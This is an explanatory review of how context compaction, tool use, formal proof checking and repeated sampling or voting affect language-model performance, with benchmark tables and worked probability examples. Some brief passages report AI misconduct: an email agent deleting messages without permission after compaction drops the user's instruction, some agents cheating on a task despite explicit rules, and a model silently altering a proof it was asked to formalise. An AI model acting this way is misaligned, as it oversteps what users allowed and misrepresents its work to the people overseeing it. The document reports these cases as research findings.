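Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, which has since been superseded, on four kinds of task. The scores run from 0 to 100:

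| Method | Questions about code (up to 4.2 million tokens) | Research in 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Questions that need almost every line (131,000) | Questions that need almost every pair of lines (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, code only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
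| Recursive method, one level of model calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive method, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone could not do the document task because its window holds only 272,000 tokens. Putting the documents in a file was enough to solve most of the task, since each answer depends on only a few documents. Compaction did worst on questions where the answer depends on every pair of lines, because a summary discards most of the lines. But GPT-5 alone also failed on those questions, although the whole input fitted easily into its window. These questions are hard because they require so many comparisons, and code helps by making the comparisons systematically.

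The comparison with compaction is not quite fair. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used the very small GPT-5-nano to write the summaries, while the recursive method called the larger GPT-5-mini. The test with pairs also has only 20 questions.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model can pause, open a fresh context for a subproblem and receive only the answer back. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a version that stores the input as data and shows the model at most 20,000 characters of output from each block of code. Models can learn to work recursively. After training on 1,000 examples from other tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B's scores with the recursive method rose by a median of 28%.

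### What summaries leave out

Compaction does little damage when an agent's progress is already in files. Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation, and varied the threshold for compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex fell from about 60% to 38% on reproducing research papers. The study used only a few tasks, with two runs for each setting.

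Losing the reasons for earlier decisions can also hurt performance. When the harness deleted the model's reasoning before asking for a summary, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 59% to 43%, although Opus 4.6's did not fall. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes how coding agents have to rediscover recent findings after a summary compresses them too much. These findings can include failed attempts, which a model may repeat if the summary omits them.

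Rules are especially easy to lose because they often exist only in the conversation. The prompt for the program-rebuilding task contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the harness's instructions were to include constraints. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why.

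Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show that an agent can act without permission when compaction drops an instruction. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, without giving permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In one of them, the summary misstated the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent deleted ten emails.

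The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the instruction was missing. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the model sometimes violated the instruction even when it was in its context.

Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept an average of 17% of instructions across three kinds of conversation, while Salle and colleagues found that they kept 81% in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small open models and inserted the instructions into long, often unrelated texts. In the real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

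A separate list of instructions largely solves this problem. Wang and colleagues had a model extract the user's constraints and add them to each summary, and more than 90% of them survived. Saving the whole history to disk was less useful, and in Salle and colleagues' tests it never clearly improved on an ordinary summary. This may be because the agents already had their work in files, or because nothing in the summary prompts a model to look for a rule that the summary left out.

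### The same model with two memories

The clearest evidence that context management can change a model's measured ability comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and goal of each game, and is scored on how many actions this takes compared with human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, scored GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's compaction when the conversation grows long.

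| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower one. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter.

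OpenAI had already explained the likely reason in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out its plan again after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. This is a developer's account of its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with it.

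Neither experiment shows how much compaction contributed, because both also preserved the model's reasoning. The games have fixed rules and goals, so they don't test whether a summary keeps a user's changing instructions.

Early reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that the technology site had made it too. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement, so TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect. The Provider Adapter doesn't supply the rules of the games, and similar settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public set.

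ARC Prize still reports both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. But a low score with it cannot show that the games are beyond what a transformer can compute, because Astra has the same layers in both tests and the same theorems apply to each forward pass.

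## What do calculators, code and solvers take over, and where do errors move?

A tool call moves a calculation from the network to ordinary software, which can run billions of steps in sequence and almost never makes an arithmetic mistake. The model still has to describe the problem to the software and interpret the result, so errors move to those two jobs.

### One multiplication through a tool call

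Suppose a user asks for the product of 31,415,926,535,897,932,384 and 27,182,818,284,590,452,353, the first 20 digits of π and of e. The school method needs 20 × 20 = 400 products of single digits and then the sum of 20 lines. At ten tokens per digit product, that is 4,000 tokens before the sum, and with one mistake per thousand products, about a third of such traces would contain an error. With a code interpreter, the model writes one line:

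```
print(31415926535897932384 * 27182818284590452353)
```

The harness runs this line in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and adds the output, 853973422267356706510386982199967699552, to the text. Each stage can fail in a different way.

| Stage | In this example | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the need | The model decides to use Python | It guesses the product, or calls a tool that doesn't exist |
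| Translate the problem | It writes the line of code | It describes a different problem or writes faulty code |
| Run the tool | The harness executes the code | The program runs out of time or memory, or the sandbox breaks |
| Read the result | Later passes read the output | The model misreads or ignores the output |
| Use the result | The model gives the product as its answer | It takes the output to prove more than it does |

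The model still copies 40 digits into the program and 39 into the answer. If it swaps two digits when writing the program, Python returns the exact product of the wrong numbers, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

### Limits that disappear and limits that stay

Serial depth no longer limits the work that the tool does, because a loop of a billion dependent steps takes no more code than a loop of ten.

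The steps are also exact if the tool suits the task. Python multiplies whole numbers of any size exactly, but it stores ordinary decimals with limited precision, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Careful programmers therefore add up money in whole cents.

A computationally hard problem stays hard when a model hands it to a tool. An interpreter can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in far less than a second, but no known method for ordinary computers would recover them from their product within a lifetime. Harnesses also stop programs that exceed a time limit.

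A solver takes over more than a calculator does, because it also searches for the answer. To plan a rota, the model writes the rules as clauses, and the solver looks for a rota that satisfies them all. The model still has to get every rule right.

### From word problems to puzzles

In November 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models. OpenAI's Codex model wrote a short Python program for each school-level word problem in GSM8K, and an interpreter ran it to compute the answer. Accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary written reasoning. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell to 23.1% with written reasoning but only to 61.2% with programs. The larger numbers didn't change which quantities to add or multiply, so most of the extra errors in the written answers must have been arithmetic.

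Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) later used the same idea to respond to the Apple study of reasoning models and puzzles. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, they gave two OpenAI models one of the study's puzzles, River Crossing, which asks how N actors and their N agents can cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

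Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini failed the river-crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and it sometimes labeled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved puzzles with up to five pairs. They usually used breadth-first search, which tries every position reachable in one crossing, then every position reachable in two, and so on. With five pairs, there are at most 2,048 (2¹¹) positions to try.

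With 20 pairs and a boat for four, the river-crossing puzzle has up to 2.2 trillion positions, so the model has to find a pattern instead of searching. GPT-4o wrote a program for a flawed pattern. Python ran it without exposing the flaw, and GPT-4o presented the resulting list of illegal moves as a solution. o4-mini's first pattern was also wrong, but the model simulated the crossings in Python, which exposed the error, and then found a pattern that worked. Khan and colleagues published individual chats and no success rates, so their experiment shows that both outcomes can happen but not how often.

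Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, with their non-reasoning counterparts on four puzzles from the Apple study. They ran each test five times at sizes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Without tools, no model solved any puzzle of size 9 or above. In another condition, the model wrote a program and a Python interpreter ran it. The table gives the number of successes out of five with Python, which was the same at every size.

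| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of checkers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant scores make sense, because a correct program usually works at every size and a wrong one fails at every size. Writing the code was not enough by itself, since all the models failed the Towers of Hanoi with nine or more disks when they had to write a program and then carry it out in text. Python did not always help either, as DeepSeek-V3 solved Blocks World with three blocks four times out of five without tools but only once with Python.

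With three checkers of each colour, Checker Jumping has only 140 possible arrangements, so breadth-first search finds the 15-move solution almost instantly. Song and colleagues conclude from models' failures on this puzzle that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools, but the models must have written faulty programs, misunderstood the rules or printed the moves in the wrong form. Because the interpreter's output directly became their answer, they had no chance to look at an error and try again, which o4-mini did in the River Crossing chat.

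The River Crossing scores are doubtful for another reason. Song and colleagues say they kept the Apple study's boat sizes, but with those sizes the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. For DeepSeek-R1's reported solutions for 7 to 13 pairs, either the boat was larger than they say or their checker accepted illegal moves.

### Translating a contract once

Many practical tasks mix language with calculation. A transport contract, for example, may set different rates for different distances and add a surcharge that depends on the price of diesel. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) use a language model once per contract to translate it into a graph of rules that an ordinary program can execute. For each event, such as a delivery, the small model gpt-5-mini selects the relevant clauses and passes the facts to the program.

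They compared this system with larger models that read the whole contract again for every event and worked out the result themselves. The test had 100 events for each of four real contracts:

| Contract | Rule graph with gpt-5-mini | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 100% | 74% | 91% | 73% | 69% |
| Energy supply | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
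| Transport | 98% | 22% | 46% | 45% | 30% |
| Municipal services | 100% | 36% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Overall | 99.5% | 58.0% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The rule graph also used about a tenth as many tokens as GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning. But Sójka and Kowalczyk work for Delos AI, the company that built the winning system and already uses it to process customers' bills. The competing models, since replaced by newer ones, had no code interpreter, so the test doesn't show whether the special rule language does better than a large model that writes a Python program for the same contract.

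The result is also weak evidence about new contracts, because the 400 events test only four translations and the difficult interpretation happened before the test began. Sójka and Kowalczyk did take care with the reference answers. Lawyers and other experts interpreted the contracts, and a separate program that did not use the graph calculated the correct results.

Another language model classified the failures and found that arithmetic caused less than one error per model. In 71% of the failures, the model had used the wrong variable or condition, such as applying one tier's rate to a shipment in another tier. A calculator would not have prevented these errors, because the model would have entered the wrong numbers.

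The rule graph made only two errors, both from gpt-5-mini. The model selected the wrong clause in one and left out some of the facts the program needed in the other. A stricter input format can catch missing facts, but it can't catch a wrong clause with complete inputs, because the request looks valid.

### Calling a tool too rarely or too often

Models differ in how often they use an available tool. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models competition mathematics problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Not using the tool is not necessarily a mistake, since GPT-5 solved 67.5% of the problems without any tool and 71.9% with one available.

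The benefit of access to Python varied just as much. It raised o4-mini's accuracy from 45.1% to 64.4% but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 30.0% to 28.7%. The average across the seven models rose from 37.8% to 43.3%.

A model can also call a tool that it doesn't have, or use one that doesn't fit the question. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for these errors with two tasks, one in which the model has no tools and one in which it has only an irrelevant tool. The paper argues that training a model to reason better makes both errors more common. A harness can easily reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but it is much harder to reject a call that uses a real tool for the wrong purpose.

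### The right answer to the wrong problem

An error in the translation can be hard to notice because the tool still processes the faulty input correctly. Suppose a hospital rota must not put Anna and Ben on duty together on Monday. With a for "Anna works" and b for "Ben works", the correct clause is (not a or not b). If the model writes "not a and not b" instead, neither of them can work on Monday. The solver may then correctly report that no rota satisfies the formula, even though one would satisfy the hospital's actual requirements.

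A solver's answer is easier to check when it returns a rota than when it reports that none exists. Someone can compare a rota with the original rules, but even a flawless proof of impossibility applies only to the clauses the model wrote, which may not match those rules. A sensible harness therefore has the model test its clauses on a few small cases with known answers before accepting that no rota exists.

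Tools that keep track of information have the same weakness, because they can reliably store a conclusion that is wrong. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), models played a deduction game with a table of the remaining possibilities. The table improved their play considerably, and when only a minority of the players had it, the group's accusations were still almost as accurate as when everyone did. But GPT-4o-mini made incorrect deductions about as often with the table as without it.

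### Runs that fail, and runs that differ

Some failures happen in the software around the model and are unrelated to what transformers can compute. A program may exceed its memory limit, a library may be missing, a website may not respond, or an agent may lose its sandbox halfway through a task. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that the sandbox's limits on processors and memory alone could change a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, by six percentage points.

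Even when the tools work, an agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra measured this with τ-bench, in which an agent must follow a company's rules and use tools to look up or change orders while handling requests from simulated customers. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all of eight attempts.

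If every task had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been only about 2%. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, while GPT-4o completed others nearly every time. That model is long out of date, but an average success rate still hides this difference, which matters to a company that handles thousands of similar requests. A deterministic tool makes only its own part repeatable. Sójka and Kowalczyk's program always gives the same result for the same clauses and facts, but gpt-5-mini still has to choose them each time.

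### Ignored results and misplaced trust

A correct tool result helps only if the model uses it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examines six models that call tools to inspect images, for example to enlarge a detail, across five benchmarks. It uses interventions to separate the effect of what a tool returns from the effect of calling it. Some models called tools without using the evidence returned, while others used the evidence but planned their calls badly. Most of the average gain came from a minority of cases in which the model planned its calls well and also used the evidence well, so a higher benchmark score doesn't show that the typical tool call helped.

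The opposite mistake is to trust a result too much. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A program that tests n from 0 to 39 finds a prime every time, but n = 40 gives 1,681 = 41 × 41. The code works and the model reads its output correctly, but 40 examples do not prove a claim about infinitely many numbers.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this kind of error "tool-induced myopia". Their study excluded tool failures and considered only solutions with the right final answer. Access to Python reduced arithmetic errors but made unjustified steps and unsupported assumptions more common. They read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, and 54.3% relied on computed examples where the problem required an argument. Because they chose these solutions for looking suspicious, the percentage is not an estimate of how common the error is.

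They also say that reasoning consistently gets worse with tools, but their results are less uniform. GPT-5, acting as the judge, preferred the solutions written without Python for five of the seven models and those written with Python for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. Solutions with more tool calls usually scored worse, perhaps partly because harder problems lead to more calls.

Instructing GPT-4.1 to treat code only as a source of hints improved its reasoning, according to the judge, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training it to prefer well-argued solutions improved the reasoning further and raised accuracy slightly, to 27.6%. A lucky shortcut to the right answer may be good enough for a user who needs only a number, but not when the task is to show that something always holds, such as that a program never deletes the wrong file.

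### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a model can use unreliable methods to look for proofs, such as sampling many attempts, and rely on the checker to reject the bad ones. This removes almost every source of error after a statement is translated into Lean. But the checker cannot determine whether the formal statement means what the author's original sentence meant.

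*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to the following. Let n be the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the sum of two whole numbers, and let r be 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This statement has no meaning as written, because every whole number is the sum of itself and 0, so there is no such n. But a common Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts a proof of the statement.

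A translator can avoid this trap by using Nat.find, another function in Lean's mathematical library. It returns the smallest number with some property but requires a proof that such a number exists, and the translation would not compile without that proof. Lean can therefore detect the missing assumption, but only if the translator chooses a definition that requires it.

A model can also change a proof when translating it into Lean, while keeping the theorem the same. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they told Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a different proof from the one they had supplied.

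Their main example is a proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI claims to have shown that some smooth flows break down in a finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean version of the proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared two of the paper's intermediate results with the closest results in the Lean code, using Astra to help find discrepancies.

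In the first, the paper controls m derivatives of one function with m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes its result weaker. In the second, the bound and the proof method both differ. Lean's acceptance therefore does not confirm either result as the paper states it.

Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the proof in OpenAI's paper is wrong. For someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, a different valid proof is just as good, provided the main formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's intermediate results can't cite the Lean version as a check of it.

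They also report errors in the translated statements themselves. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified items. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined a book for which Meta claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements, and could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. Another member, Brian Nugent, found that the successful parts of the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Lean's library. These are comments on individual books, not an audit of all 26. Still, Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations preserved the original meaning, and those checks missed errors that experts found quickly.

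Bastounis and colleagues go further, arguing that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem. Their proof uses definitions like the definition of n above, but with equations for which no algorithm can always determine whether the number exists. It rules out a translator that decides correctly in every such case, but not one that handles ordinary definitions and reports that it can't settle the others.

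Someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof. How much work this saves depends on the theorem. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The theorem's statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, so a reader can check in a minute that it matches what Fermat meant. A statement about fluid flow requires formal definitions of derivatives, smoothness and what counts as a solution, and a mistake in any of them could change what Lean has proved.

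## What do repeated sampling, voting and verifiers add?

A system can run the same model on the same problem many times, then choose an answer by vote or with a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. Repeated sampling can make a system more reliable, or help it find a right answer that the model rarely produces. But the attempts run in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent steps is no longer than in a single attempt.

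### A wider circuit with the same depth

Suppose a circuit with a million gates and depth 100 reproduces a model's single-pass answer to a yes-or-no question. A thousand passes on the same prompt need a thousand copies of the circuit, and one majority gate can combine their votes, giving about a billion gates but a depth of only 101. In general, polynomially many copies of a polynomial-size circuit still have polynomial size, and the vote adds only a fixed number of layers, so the system stays within TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such system can track the five cups through every list of shuffles.

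The copies give different answers only because they use different random numbers, and a TC0 circuit has none. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) handles this by treating the random numbers as extra inputs. Suppose the vote is right noticeably more than half of the time on every problem of a given size. Repeating it polynomially many times and taking the majority answer makes the chance of an error on any one problem smaller than one divided by the number of possible problems. The chances of error on all the problems then add up to less than one, so at least one list of random numbers gives the right answer on every problem of that size. That list can be built into the circuit, which then needs no randomness.

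The argument also covers attempts with a trace of constant length, since a fixed number of passes still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. Mirtaheri and colleagues apply it to a problem in which a network has two separate parts and the model must decide which of two points is connected to a starting point. If TC0 does not contain every problem that a machine can solve with about log n bits of memory, then for infinitely many network sizes there is a network on which a vote among polynomially many constant-length traces does barely better than a coin flip. A single trace of polynomial length can solve every case.

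A thousand 1,000-token traces together contain as many tokens as one million-token trace, but their longest chain of dependent steps is only about a thousandth as long.

### When a vote helps

If a question has two possible answers and each of k samples is right with probability p, the vote is right when more than half of the samples are. For an odd k, the probability of this is the sum of C(k, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)^(k − j) over every j above k/2, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of k. The results depend heavily on whether p is above or below one half:

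| Samples | Vote is right if p = 0.55 | Vote is right if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. It wins with 20% of the samples if the other 80% are split evenly among 80 different wrong answers. But if 30% of the samples are right and 40% give the same wrong answer, taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

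The p in this formula applies to a single question, so a model's average benchmark score can't be substituted for it. A model that scores 55% may get 55% of the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, in which case voting would change nothing.

In *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that a reliable vote takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most common wrong one. In the table, Δ is 0.1 when p is 0.55, so 1/Δ² is 100, and a vote over 101 samples is indeed fairly reliable. If Δ were 0.01, the vote would need about 10,000 samples, because chance fluctuations can easily erase a small lead.

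A verifier that always scores the right answer highest needs only about 1/Δ samples, or 100 when Δ is 0.01, because only one of them has to be right. This is a worst-case figure because it assumes only that the right answer's probability is at least Δ. When that probability is 0.55, four samples include a right answer 96% of the time.

### Finding a rare right answer

Coverage is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.01, coverage is about 63% for 100 samples and more than 99% for 500. A vote would not help here if any wrong answer came up more than 1% of the time, but a perfect verifier would pick out the right answer whenever it appeared, so the system's success rate would equal its coverage.

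Repeated sampling looked very promising in 2024. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

The formula also shows that those problems varied widely in difficulty for the model. If every problem had p = 0.159, 250 samples would have solved practically all of them. But 44% remained unsolved, so the model's chance on most of those must have been well below 1% per sample. More samples help most with problems that a model solves occasionally. They add nothing on problems it always solves and almost nothing on those it practically never solves.

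Blind guessing is the extreme case. Suppose the solution is a string of 40 bits, and nothing in the problem makes one guess better than another. There are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, so p is about 10⁻¹² and the system needs about 10¹² samples on average. A model that wrote ten guesses per second would take about 3,500 years.

Feedback can make the same search easy. If the checker reports how many bits are right before the first mistake, the model can flip the first wrong bit and try again, finding the solution in at most 41 guesses. But each guess depends on the feedback from the previous one, so the attempts can't run in parallel.

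Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer can use feedback of this kind. Their construction combines several expert transformers into one wider network, which receives the score of each attempt and learns which expert to imitate on the problem at hand. For a physics equation, for example, it might try several numerical methods and choose the one with the smallest error. Its attempts improve, unlike independent samples, which have the same chance of success every time. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the method can't do better than the best of its experts.

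### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Few tasks come with a perfect verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) questions whether a system can keep sampling until it gets a right answer, because unit tests and language-model judges sometimes accept wrong ones. Unit tests run a program on only a few chosen inputs, so a sorting program that deletes repeated numbers will pass if none of those inputs contain repeats.

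Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, the share that are wrong is

(1 − p)·f / (p + (1 − p)·f).

For f = 1%, this gives:

| Chance that one sample is right | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

If p is 0.01 and a verifier misjudges one answer in a hundred, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong, because it checks 99 wrong answers for every right one. The harder the problem is for the model, the more accurate the verifier has to be. The number of samples does not appear in the formula, so a system that returns the first accepted answer does not become more accurate with a larger sampling budget.

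Rejecting right answers is much less serious than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier rejects half of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the system needs about twice as many samples, but everything it returns is still correct. A second verifier reduces false acceptances only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. For example, a second set of tests that also lacked repeated numbers would still accept the faulty sorting program.

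### One long trace or many short ones

Developers must divide a fixed number of tokens between making traces longer and sampling more of them. Mirtaheri and colleagues argue that, for tasks with many dependent steps, shortening each trace slightly can require exponentially more traces to compensate.

They first assume, for simplicity, that a trace can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. Suppose the network consists of two separate paths of 100 points each, with the labels in random order. A trace can follow a path from one end to the other with 99 lookups. With 49 or fewer, there is always a stretch that the trace has not checked on either path, so its lookups would give the same results if the two paths crossed there. The trace is then right exactly half of the time, so the correct answer has no lead for voting to amplify.

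The second kind of network has a series of junctions. A short and a long route lead from each junction to the next, and nothing at the junction shows which is which. If the long route is twice as long as the short one, a trace that picks at random travels 1.5 times the shortest distance on average. A trace whose budget is a fixed percentage below that average can reach the end only if it picks the short route more than half the time, by a fixed margin. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions, so a vote among such traces needs exponentially many of them.

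Mirtaheri and colleagues concede that their lookup rule has no direct theoretical backing, so they also tested it in experiments. They trained four-layer transformers on networks with up to five junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. Some models learned from traces of only the shortest path, and others from traces of a depth-first search, which goes back to the last junction when it reaches a dead end. With five junctions, the models trained on search traces were always right, while none of the other models' traces reached the goal.

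The models trained only on shortest paths could not distinguish the right turning from the wrong ones, so they guessed. Random guessing finds the shortest path through five junctions with a probability of 1 in 768. By the coverage formula, it would take about 2,300 samples and a perfect verifier to succeed 95% of the time, whereas a search model would need a single trace. On networks with three junctions, the results of repeated sampling followed this formula.

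Three open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters behaved similarly. They did better than guessing only once each trace reached roughly 1,000 tokens, and voting helped only after that. Mirtaheri and colleagues add that once traces are long enough, lengthening them further helps less and less, and drawing more samples can become a better use of compute. They make no claim about tasks beyond these network puzzles.

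A model can also learn to write longer traces from its own samples. In another experiment, a model trained on direct paths generated many attempts. A checker kept the ones that reached the goal, and the model then trained on those. Some of these traces backed out of dead ends, which none of the original training examples did. After four rounds on networks with three junctions, the share of valid traces rose from 21% to 92%, and the traces were longer.

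*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several traces by the same model for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest trace raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over a random choice, while choosing the longest lowered it. But the models determined when to stop, and a model that has made a mistake tends to keep writing. An unusually long trace can therefore be a sign of faulty reasoning even if the task requires a minimum length.

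### Voting on every step

Voting on complete answers works badly for long tasks, because small errors compound until hardly any answer is free of mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that votes after every step instead. The system solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

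For each move, the system calls the small model gpt-4.1-mini with the current disk positions, the previous move and the strategy. The model replies with the next move and the new positions. The system collects replies until one is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning positions to the next call.

The probability that the right reply wins has a simple formula if it has only one wrong rival. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong reply wins by k, and swap every vote. The right reply now wins by k, and because it has k more votes than its rival, the new sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the old one. The right reply therefore wins with probability

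1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the probability that the whole task succeeds. For 20 disks:

| Accuracy per call | No vote | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The zeros are rounded. Without a vote, an accuracy of 99.9% gives a success probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

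The number of calls per step rises slowly as tasks get longer. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, so a lead of three votes needs little more than three calls per step when the model is nearly always right. At 99.9% accuracy, raising k by one allows a task about 1,000 times as long. The total for s steps therefore grows as s·ln s. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and needed slightly more than three million calls. They chose gpt-4.1-mini because it was much cheaper than the reasoning model o3-mini, although o3-mini made fewer mistakes per step.

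In this system, the votes on each step run in parallel, but the million steps still run one after another. The depth comes from this sequence of calls, each starting from the positions the last one produced, while voting only keeps mistakes from ending the run.

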